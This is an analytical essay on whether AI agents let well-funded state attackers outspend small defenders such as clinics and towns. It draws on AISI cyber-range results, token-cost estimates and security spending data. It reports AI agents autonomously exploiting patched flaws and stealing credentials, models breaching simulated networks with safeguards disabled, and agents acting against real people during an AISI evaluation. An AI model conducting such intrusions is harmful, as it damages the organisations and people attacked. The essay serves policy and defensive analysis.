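# Do State-Backed Attackers Outspend Ordinary Defenders? Computing Power and Money in AI-Enabled Cyber Conflict

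## The argument that AI favours attackers with more money

In a computer intrusion, an outsider enters a network without its owner's permission, usually to steal data, lock it until the owner pays, or damage the machines. Until recently, people did most of this work, with software helping on some tasks. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, can now carry out much of an intrusion by themselves. They tend to get further the longer they run, and running them costs money. Some security analysts conclude that AI will favour whoever can spend the most, and that governments' hacking groups will pull further ahead of the hospitals, towns and small firms they might attack.

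*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) makes the most careful version of this argument. Caleb Withers is a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His report came out in September 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Security staff divide an intrusion into stages. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a widely used list of fourteen. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published by Booz Allen, a defence contractor that sells cyber services, uses seven. Three are enough for most purposes: finding a way in, moving through the network, and doing what the attacker came to do.

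The attacker starts by looking at what the target exposes to the internet, such as websites, remote-login pages and the names of its staff. An organisation's attack surface is all the systems, accounts and software through which someone could enter. Some ways in need little technical skill. In phishing, for example, an employee follows a link in a deceptive email and types a password into a fake login page. Other ways in rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an outsider can abuse. An exploit is a working method of abusing the flaw, and a patch is the change that removes it.

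Language models have written fluent phishing emails for years, and Withers reported in 2025 that experts still saw this as AI's largest contribution to attacks. AI's contribution to exploits has since caught up. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described a system that Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It compares the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infers what flaw the patch was meant to fix, drafts an exploit and launches it. The quality of AI-written exploits is uneven. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

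An attacker who breaks into a network often starts on one unimportant machine. From there the attacker sets up access that survives a restart, collects passwords, gains administrator rights and moves from machine to machine, aiming to control the whole network. This takes human experts hours, days or weeks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models do it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or AI agents practise attacks or are tested. One AISI-built range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

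That network was small and weakly defended. In the newest result, published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke through a network with stronger security controls in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The designers had planted no route for them to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

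The final stage of an attack depends on the attacker's aim. A spy copies files quietly, perhaps for months, while a criminal may use ransomware to encrypt the victim's files and then sell back the key. An agent can pick out sensitive files, disguise outgoing data as normal traffic or identify the systems the victim most depends on, all of which Withers lists as uses of AI. Agents can also work quickly. A financially motivated attacker used a group of cooperating agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

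Two attacks could each be called the first that AI ran from start to finish. One hit Taiwan's government in August 2026, according to an Israeli security firm cited by the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The other, the exploit_agent operation, targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, and Google disclosed it in November. Google's analysts add that such tools leave traces that are easy to notice, which would be a bigger problem for spies than for thieves.

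### Why an agent costs money to run

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and developers charge by the token. Each token takes a lot of arithmetic on expensive chips. The computing power used to run a finished model is called inference compute, as distinct from the computing power used to train it.

An agent inside a network uses tokens quickly because it repeatedly issues a command, reads the machine's response and reasons about it, and many of its attempts lead nowhere. When NIST, the American standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, it set a limit of 100 million tokens. Withers put the price of leading models at tens of dollars per million output tokens. At $20 per million, 100 million output tokens would cost $2,000. A run that reached NIST's limit would cost less, because developers charge less for text that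 a model reads, and an agent reads far more than it writes.

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten. An attacker would also have to pay for the nine failures, so the figure that matters is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls when runs get cheaper or when a better model fails less often. Longer runs also help, at least with recent models. The Decoder's *new claude mythos becomes the first ai model to clear all cyberattack* shows these models' progress through the range climbing steeply beyond a million tokens.

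Attackers can avoid paying for tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines, although they must then pay for chips and electricity. A closed model is available only through its developer. The exploit_agent system used locally hosted models alongside frontier models, the most capable at a given date. Other attackers steal computing power. SecurityBrief US reported a case in which an intruder got into a victim's cloud account, turned on its AI services and applied for a larger allowance of graphics chips. Such efforts suggest that computing costs enough to matter to attackers.

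### States, criminals and ordinary defenders

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into six kinds, including political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. The argument about money depends on two of them, states and criminals.

A state-backed attacker is a hacking group that is part of a government, or is paid or directed by one. These groups aim to spy, steal industrial secrets or commit sabotage. Withers cites two operations, neither of which had to earn back its costs. In the first, according to US intelligence agencies, Chinese state-sponsored groups have positioned themselves inside US critical infrastructure so that they can disrupt it in a crisis. The second was NotPetya, Russian malware from 2017 that posed as ransomware but offered no means of recovery. It did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide.

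Criminals who seek profit have to earn back their costs, so the payment they expect limits what they can sensibly spend on one victim. A gang that spends more on breaking into a clinic than the clinic will pay loses money. A state has to divide its budget among many targets, but no expected ransom limits what it can spend on any one of them.

In practice, state-backed and criminal attackers overlap. Lohn notes that criminals often live in countries that shield them from foreign police, and that some take direction from the host government. Some criminal organisations include government hackers working a second job. It is also unclear who paid in the recent cases. Google found Russian-language comments in the code of exploit_agent but named neither a group nor a state, and China's link to the Taiwan attack is only suspected. Outsiders can often tell that an attack used a lot of computing power,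 but not who paid for it.

An ordinary defender is an organisation, such as a rural hospital, a town or a small firm, whose main business is not technology and which has few or no security staff. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for much the same group, which depends on old software, has trouble filling security jobs and struggles to follow standard advice. A major bank, by contrast, can pay skilled people to watch its network around the clock.

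However, ordinary defenders do not rely entirely on themselves. Lohn points out that the target and the defender are often different organisations. A small firm may buy antivirus software from one company and protection against floods of malicious traffic from another, and it relies on its software makers to find and patch flaws. The budget of a small firm or a town hall therefore leaves out some of the spending that protects it.

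### Why expensive AI might undo the defenders' advantage

Withers frames his report around the offense-defense balance, which in money terms is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of attacker spending. The usual view is that attackers start ahead, because a defender has to secure the whole attack surface while an attacker needs only one gap. Automation has worked against that advantage. Once a spam filter or malware scanner exists, checking another million messages or files costs almost nothing. Attackers can automate too, but defenders gain more from tools that cover everything cheaply because they have a sprawling network to protect.

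Frontier models could break this pattern, because their cost grows with use. Suppose, for illustration, that a town runs 500 systems. A conventional scanner checks each one for a cent, or $5 for all of them. Now suppose that only a frontier model can find the flaws that matter, and that it needs $1,000 of computing per system. Full coverage costs the town $500,000, while an attacker can pick one promising system and examine it just as thoroughly for $1,000. Specialists who test systems for weaknesses have always charged for each day of work, and few organisations can afford to have one examine everything they own. Withers suggests that frontier AI could come to resemble that labour market more than it resembles ordinary software.

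Withers argues that an attacker who wants the best available result can still find uses for more money, even though AI keeps getting cheaper. The price of any given level of ability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers kept launching their most advanced models at high prices, and those models kept improving with hours of extra running time. He also doubts that a defender could pay once, find all the flaws and be done, because complex software contains so many vulnerabilities that, for practical purposes, a stronger or longer search keeps finding more.

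A more familiar worry about AI and hacking is that AI makes attacks cheap. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI turns rare expertise into a commodity and gives average criminals an outsized advantage. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* likewise expects that as models improve, the cost of a successful break-in will fall and the volume of attacks will rise. Routine attacks could become cheap for everyone while the best attacks stay expensive. These two effects would benefit different attackers, because cheap attacks help people who could not previously afford to attack, and a rich state gains comparatively little from them.

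Withers hedged the argument heavily. He argued that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them respond at the speed of automated attacks and watch more of their networks than any human team could. Defenders can also pool what they learn about threats, which attackers working in secret often cannot. He expected AI to keep favouring defenders "on the margin", but thought a shift towards attackers was plausible in the coming years. He gave the attackers' side more room "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger" but because such a shift would do so much harm. How much the cost of inference matters will depend on how much future tools gain from extra spending, and Withers called the outcome "not predetermined".

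Withers was even more cautious when he discussed the report in December 2025 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Withers, 2025). He said of running costs that "we're not there yet". He also described a model that would watch for security patches, work out how to exploit the flaws they fixed and attack whoever ran the software, but he thought the models of the day could do this only in the simplest cases. Google reported such a system eleven months later. His caution about what agents could do was soon out of date, but we cannot tell from this whether his caution about cost is too.

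### The argument in five premises

The version of the argument that names states and hospitals is stronger than anything Withers wrote. Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. More computing buys more successful attacks.
2. An attacker can spend all of its computing on a chosen target, while a defender must cover everything it owns.
3. Ordinary defenders cannot pay for the computing they would need.
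4. State-backed attackers can pay for it, and do.
5. Shared tools and access to better models do not close the gap.

Conclusion: AI widens the gap between state-backed attackers and ordinary defenders.

The gap is a compute asymmetry, a difference in the computing power that attacker and defender can each use on the same target. The argument depends on all of its premises. If extra computing power stopped improving the chance of success, a large budget would not help. If a defender could concentrate its effort as the attacker does, a small budget might be enough. And a state that could afford a huge computing bill but preferred to spend the money on people, or on a stolen password, would not widen the gap.

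The first two premises are Withers's own, though he puts them as possibilities. He also supplies part of the third, warning that full coverage may become too expensive for defenders in general, but he does not single out small ones. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* addresses ordinary defenders more directly. It finds that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the resources, expertise or incentives to use AI for defence, or do not trust the available systems. Of these obstacles, only the lack of resources is about money. For the fourth premise, Withers offers little beyond the remark that the cost problem will matter most with "motivated, well-resourced attackers". He does not estimate what any state spends on inference.

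The fifth premise comes from other writers. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, asserts outright that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI will not close the gap. It argues that there is too little time, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos's abilities within six to eighteen months, and the article treats even that as optimistic. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the dual use gap*, blames distribution, saying that the danger is growing faster than anyone can get defences to everybody who needs them. IAPS is more hopeful. It favours giving key defenders early access to the strongest models, as Anthropic does for major technology companies and the maintainers of critical software, and argues that this can buy time. Withers falls somewhere in between. He writes that widely available tools for finding flaws could spread among defenders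 generally, but he thinks overburdened defenders are unlikely to take up sophisticated AI unless it is clearly and immediately useful to them. He also raises the possibility of a phased release, in which a powerful new tool is used first on critical software, so that developers have time to fix the flaws it finds before it becomes widely available.

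## Three meanings of "outspend"

The word "outspend" can refer to at least three comparisons, and the same two sides can come out differently on each.

- Total spending: everything that attackers spend in a year, against everything that defenders spend.
- Spending on one target: what an attacker spends on breaking into a particular organisation, against what that organisation and its suppliers spend on protecting it over the same period.
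- The effect of the next dollar: how far an extra dollar of attack raises the chance of a break-in, against how far an extra dollar of defence lowers it.

The offense-defense balance depends on how much one more dollar achieves for each side. If an extra dollar of attack does twice as much as an extra dollar of defense, the defender must spend two dollars to offset each dollar the attacker adds.

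The comparisons can give different answers, as an invented example shows. A thousand clinics each spend $50,000 a year on security. One gang divides $2 million equally among attacks on ten of them and has a 60% chance of breaking into each. Another $10,000 of computing would raise that chance to 61%. If a targeted clinic spent another $10,000 on security keys, small devices that staff need to log in, the chance would fall to 40%.

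| Comparison | Clinics | Gang | Who leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | $50 million | $2 million | Clinics, 25 to 1 |
| Spending on one targeted clinic | $50,000 | $200,000 | Gang, 4 to 1 |
| Effect of another $10,000 at that clinic | Risk falls by 20 points | Risk rises by 1 point | Clinic, 20 to 1 |

The gang spends four times as much as the clinic it attacks, but spending more would gain it little, while the clinic has neglected the keys, which are cheap. If the benefit of the keys is proportional to their cost, $500 worth of them offsets $10,000 of extra computing by the gang.

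That result assumes the clinic knows that the gang has chosen it. If no clinic knows, all thousand have to buy keys, spending $10 million to prevent an expected two break-ins, or $5 million per break-in. The gang can spend an extra $10,000 on each of its ten targets, $100,000 in all, to gain an expected tenth of a break-in, or $1 million per break-in. Whether defence is cheaper than attack therefore depends on which defenders' spending is counted. A dollar of defence changes the expected number of break-ins by twenty times as much as a dollar of attack at the chosen clinic, but by only a fifth as much across all the clinics. The keys would also stop other intruders, so this calculation understates their value.

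The effect of the next dollar also depends on how much both sides have already spent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that further increases tend to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. To see why, suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently and equally well. The attacker can get in through any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds a given flaw with probability x, the chance that only the attacker finds it is x(1 − x). When each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has a 61% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. That chance rises to 94% when each side finds 50%, then falls to 61% at 90% and 9% at 99%, because the defender has fixed almost every flaw.

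Updates add new flaws to real software, and even security fixes can introduce them, so the defender's end of this curve is hard to reach. A small organisation may also never move along the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that the theory assumes defenders notice the risk and respond by spending more, which many don't.

The value of extra computing also depends on how much room the attacker has left to improve. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled, well-resourced team can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional means. If he is right, extra computing adds little to a strong state-backed group's chance of breaking into one rural hospital. It might still let the group attack more hospitals at once, or attack them with fewer people.

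### Worldwide security spending

The market-research firm Gartner (2025) projected that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. It has since raised that figure to $217.7 billion and now expects $247.5 billion in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026). Gartner's competitor IDC estimates a higher 2026 total of $308 billion in *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026* (Perini and Soltysik, 2026).

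Ransomware gangs take in about $820 million a year. Gartner's original estimate of security spending, $213 billion, is 260 times as much, and IDC's estimate for 2026 is about 375 times as much. Between June and September, Gartner lowered its 2026 forecast by $788 million solely because of exchange rates, a change nearly as large as the gangs' annual income.

The ratio is a poor guide to who is winning, partly because security budgets cover every threat and some things that are hardly threats. The $247.5 billion includes $9 billion for consumer security software and $1.5 billion for software that handles people's requests about their own personal data. The second amount is nearly twice what the gangs collect, but that software does not keep intruders out. Gartner expects firms to spend an extra $1.08 billion in 2027 on firewalls, the devices that filter network traffic, because many existing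 ones cannot run the new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The total is too low in one respect, because Gartner counts purchased products and services but not the salaries of an organisation's own security staff. In Canada, those salaries were the largest single cost in 2023, at C$3.8 billion of the C$11 billion that businesses spent on preventing and detecting incidents, according to Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024). If other countries resemble Canada, defenders spend roughly 50% more than Gartner's figure.

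IDC's *Worldwide Security Spending to Increase by 12.2% in 2025* (2025) attributes most of this spending in every region to large and very large businesses. Perini and Soltysik estimate that five industries account for more than a third of the world total in 2026: banking, central government, capital markets, telecommunications and healthcare providers. Healthcare providers include both big hospital chains and rural clinics, so the estimate does not show how spending is divided between them.

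The last column shows roughly how much each business spends on average. These figures are Statistics Canada's spending totals divided by its approximate numbers of businesses.

| Size of business | Number of businesses | Spending on prevention and detection, 2023 | Average per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large (250 or more employees) | 5,000 | C$4.8 billion | C$960,000 |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 30,000 | C$3.6 billion | C$120,000 |
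| Small (10 to 49) | 170,000 | C$2.6 billion | C$15,000 |

An average large business spends more than sixty times as much as an average small one. A typical small business probably spends less than C$15,000, since only 56% of all the businesses surveyed reported spending anything. The survey left out businesses with fewer than ten employees and all public administration, so it has no figures for towns.

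A small firm's C$15,000 is about US$11,000. Ten runs at the limit NIST set for Kimi K3 would cost at most US$20,000, so an attacker could outspend a small firm with very little money, even though defenders worldwide spend hundreds of times what ransomware gangs collect. A large firm spends C$960,000 but defends more systems, so its lead over a small firm on any one system is less than sixty to one.

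The $820 million is the income of ransomware gangs, which spend less than they earn if they keep any profit. But it leaves out fraudsters, thieves who sell stolen data and every state-backed group. States rarely publish what they spend on hacking, and much of the public evidence comes from leaked budgets. These gaps are unlikely to reverse the comparison of totals. If all attackers together spent ten times what ransomware gangs take in, defenders would still outspend them 26 to 1.

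### Who holds the computing power

Saxe makes a similar comparison for computing, listing "far more GPUs" (the graphics chips that run most AI models) among the defenders' advantages. This is probably correct as a claim about totals, since private companies own most of the chips and few of those companies engage in hacking.

The research group Epoch AI measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners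 Explorer* (2026).

The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the latest breakdown by country, from October 2026, which uses customs records to estimate where chips went. It puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

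AI laboratories use a lot of computing power that they do not own. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both rented nearly all of this computing power, so most of it is already counted in the cloud companies' share. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6 million, or roughly three chips in ten.

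Epoch has no separate figure for governments. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of the chips involved. Some public bodies, such as the American national laboratories, own large clusters, which they also use for conventional scientific computing. Epoch warns that its "China" category means companies based in China, not the Chinese government.

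A country's stock of chips is therefore weak evidence of how much computing power its hackers use. Most chips are used to train models, answer customers' questions and choose which advertisements people see. The same objection applies to Saxe's point about defenders, because Google does not devote its 5 million H100-equivalents to checking a rural hospital's network. Cloud companies also rent chips to customers who could be attackers or defenders.

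Hackers do not need chips in their own country, either. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American export rules, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that people can use AI chips remotely, so export controls based only on where the chips are located miss some of their users. Epoch's ownership figures leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. They would also miss an intruder running a model on a victim's cloud account.

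A hacking campaign needs only a tiny share of a large country's computing power. Ten thousand runs at $2,000 each would cost $20 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about 2,500 times that, or $50 billion, on computing in 2026. China has fewer chips than the United States, but this would hardly constrain a campaign of that size. The shortage matters more for developing frontier models, because training one takes a lot of computing power in one place. A state that cannot build the best models may have to steal or borrow access to them.

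### Which comparison each premise needs

Attackers almost certainly don't outspend defenders in total, but none of the five premises requires them to. The ratio of 260 to 1 therefore does not refute the argument.

The premise that more computing buys more successful attacks requires each extra dollar to still make a difference at the amounts attackers would actually spend. If an agent stops improving after ten hours, a gang that can pay for ten hours does as well as a state that can pay for a thousand.

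The premise that attackers can concentrate their money while defenders must cover everything is about spending on one target. It explains how the gang in the example could have a twenty-fifth of the clinics' combined money and still spend four times as much as its victim.

Whether ordinary defenders can pay for the computing they would need depends on two of these comparisons. Spending on one target shows how much they can pay, including what their suppliers spend on their behalf. The effect of the next dollar determines how much they would need. If defence is cheap enough, a clinic with $50,000 can hold off an attacker with $200,000.

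The premise about states also has two parts, that a state can pay for large amounts of computing and that it does so. A state's total budget shows whether it can, but showing that it does requires evidence about particular targets. The conclusion that AI widens the gap also requires a comparison over time. Intelligence agencies could outspend a rural hospital long before AI, so AI widens the gap only if it increases the advantage that states already had.

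The last premise, that shared tools and better access do not close the gap, is about how much defenders gain from money that others spend on defence. When a software maker pays once to find a flaw and a thousand clinics install the patch, each clinic gets the benefit for a thousandth of the cost. The world's total security spending matters here to the extent that the protection it buys reaches the clinics.

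## What more computing buys an attacker

AISI has tested the first premise by letting the same models run for longer and measuring how much more they achieve. Until late 2025, extra running time raised costs but rarely improved results, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly.

### Longer runs on single tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its study with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Each organisation gave a selection of its private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, each a round of acting and reading the result. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier history so the model could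 continue.

Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples show that longer runs help, but they were too small to measure success rates precisely.

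Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

chance of success ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

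AISI's measurements stop at 50 million tokens. If the line continued, a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, would add 36 points. An attacker who could afford 5 billion tokens would then succeed 66% of the time, compared with 30% for one who could afford 50 million. But the last doubling, from 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, would cost as much as the first 2.5 billion and add the same 5 points as going from 2 million to 4 million. The line must also flatten eventually, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

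*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later paper by AISI researchers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers more models. It includes 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted each task five times, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, a model counted as "still improving" if its success rate was rising by as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, and few attackers would pay ten times as much for that gain.

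Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget on a test of fixing real software, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, models gained 0.3 points. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase added almost 12 points. Hacking seems to be closer to mathematics in how much it benefits from extra tokens, perhaps because an agent has many things to try and can quickly see whether one has worked.

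Better models also reduce the need for long runs. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. A larger token budget could not have raised the model's success rate on them.

### Long attempts and repeated attempts

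An attacker who can afford more tokens can lengthen one attempt or make several. Irregular proposed using cost per success to judge which budgets make economic sense. On a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, and the cost falls. If the budget keeps growing, the cost eventually rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, gone down a useless path or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

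AISI's example produces the same curve. The table assumes every attempt uses its whole budget, and the last row extrapolates far beyond what AISI measured.

| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Tokens spent per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 million | 3% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |
| 5 billion | 66% | 7.6 billion |

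A criminal who does not care which of a thousand clinics pays would do best to make short attempts on many of them. A success costs less than a quarter as much with 3-million-token attempts as with 50-million-token attempts.

An attacker who wants one particular network could also repeat short attempts. Sixteen attempts of 3 million tokens use slightly fewer tokens than one attempt of 50 million. If each short attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, at least one will succeed 74% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. However, repetition helps only if the failures are due to chance. If the model succeeds 8% of the time because only 8% of networks are easy for it and it cannot breach the rest, all sixteen attempts on a hard network will fail.

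The evidence suggests that repeated attempts help less than the simple calculation implies. Some of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens in a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's earlier actions change what it works with later, as in an intrusion.

### Results on simulated networks

The Last Ones tests whether a model can complete many such tasks in sequence. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with access to an ordinary machine but no passwords. It has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines, compromise the system that builds the company's software and finally copy an internal database. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt.

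Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

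Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones rose by 30 points in a month without a higher token limit. Going by the figures in AISI's example, a model would need almost 50 times as many tokens to gain 30 points by running longer. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better model can help more than a much higher token limit.

CAISI (2026), the part of NIST that tested Kimi K3 with AISI, reports that four publicly available closed models had completed the range by July. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, reached step 11.

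AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably improve further with more. McFadyen and colleagues later found that the newer version levelled off before that limit, after completing most of the attack's steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but much earlier in the attack, probably because it lacked the skill to continue. Three of the five models they examined on this range were still improving.

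AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August, after agents with internet access acted against real people during an evaluation. It resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The next range result came in December, on Zero Energy, the better-secured network, which had taken five months to design and build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

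Even the newer models still fail on some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well models find undisclosed flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rates as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Extra computing helps an attacker most when its model succeeds some of the time, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra already breaks into Zero Energy every time, so more computing could not raise its success rate there. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and there is no sign that a few more attempts would have changed that. Each new generation of models reliably breaks into some targets that earlier models breached only sometimes, and starts to have occasional success against harder ones.

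### The price of an attempt

The day after AISI published Mythos Preview's first results, the writer Drew Breunig put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. Crosley (2026) repeated the figure in a headline in April and later traced the mistake behind it in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. Breunig had applied Anthropic's price for tokens that Mythos Preview wrote, $125 per million, to all 100 million tokens in each attempt.

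AISI's limit also includes the tokens a model reads, for which Anthropic charged only $25 per million. An attempt that was all reading would have cost $2,500, a fifth of Breunig's figure.

Even that figure is too high. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A run of the same length cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

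The $85 figure for Opus is lower than Anthropic's ordinary price for input tokens. At $5 per million, 100 million tokens would cost $500, even if the model wrote nothing. An attacker could buy only 17 million for $85, so at least 83 million of the tokens must have been cheaper.

The likely explanation is a discount for reused input. A model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the software that runs an agent resends the history with every new command. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, an agent that issues 1,000 commands will send 100 million tokens, almost all of them repeats. The developer can store, or "cache", the results of processing the old text and charge much less when the same text is sent again. OpenAI, for instance, has a separate price for cached input to GPT-6 Astra, according to the vendor Falcon Internet.

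A plausible bill for Opus might look like this, if reused input costs a tenth of the normal input price:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reused input | 98 million | $0.50 | $49.00 |
| New input | 0.7 million | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Output | 1.3 million | $25.00 | $32.50 |
| Total | 100 million | | $85.00 |

This split is hypothetical, chosen to match AISI's total, but it shows how an agent can use 100 million tokens while writing only about a million.

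None of the models that AISI priced in July completed The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so an attempt cost about $425 if it used tokens in the same proportions. Crosley makes the same adjustment and arrives at "a few hundred dollars". Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, which works out to roughly $1,400 per takeover. At the newer version's rate of six in ten, the figure is about $700. Breunig's price would have implied almost $42,000 at the three-in-ten rate.

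AISI's December results are better evidence than this estimate because they include the cost of successful runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Neither model failed in a completed run, so there were no failed runs to add to these costs. The cost of breaking into this network more than halved from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the newer model writes less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens.

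These prices cover only the use of the model. An attacker also has to pay for servers and for preparing the operation, and may have to pay for access to the network. The figures for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro use their developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran both models through other companies, so an attacker's bill could differ.

### What the price means for states and criminals

At these prices, a criminal gang can afford the computing for a serious attack. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost $850, less than a tenth of what an average small Canadian firm spends on security in a year. Human labour would cost more. AISI thinks an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which comes to $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

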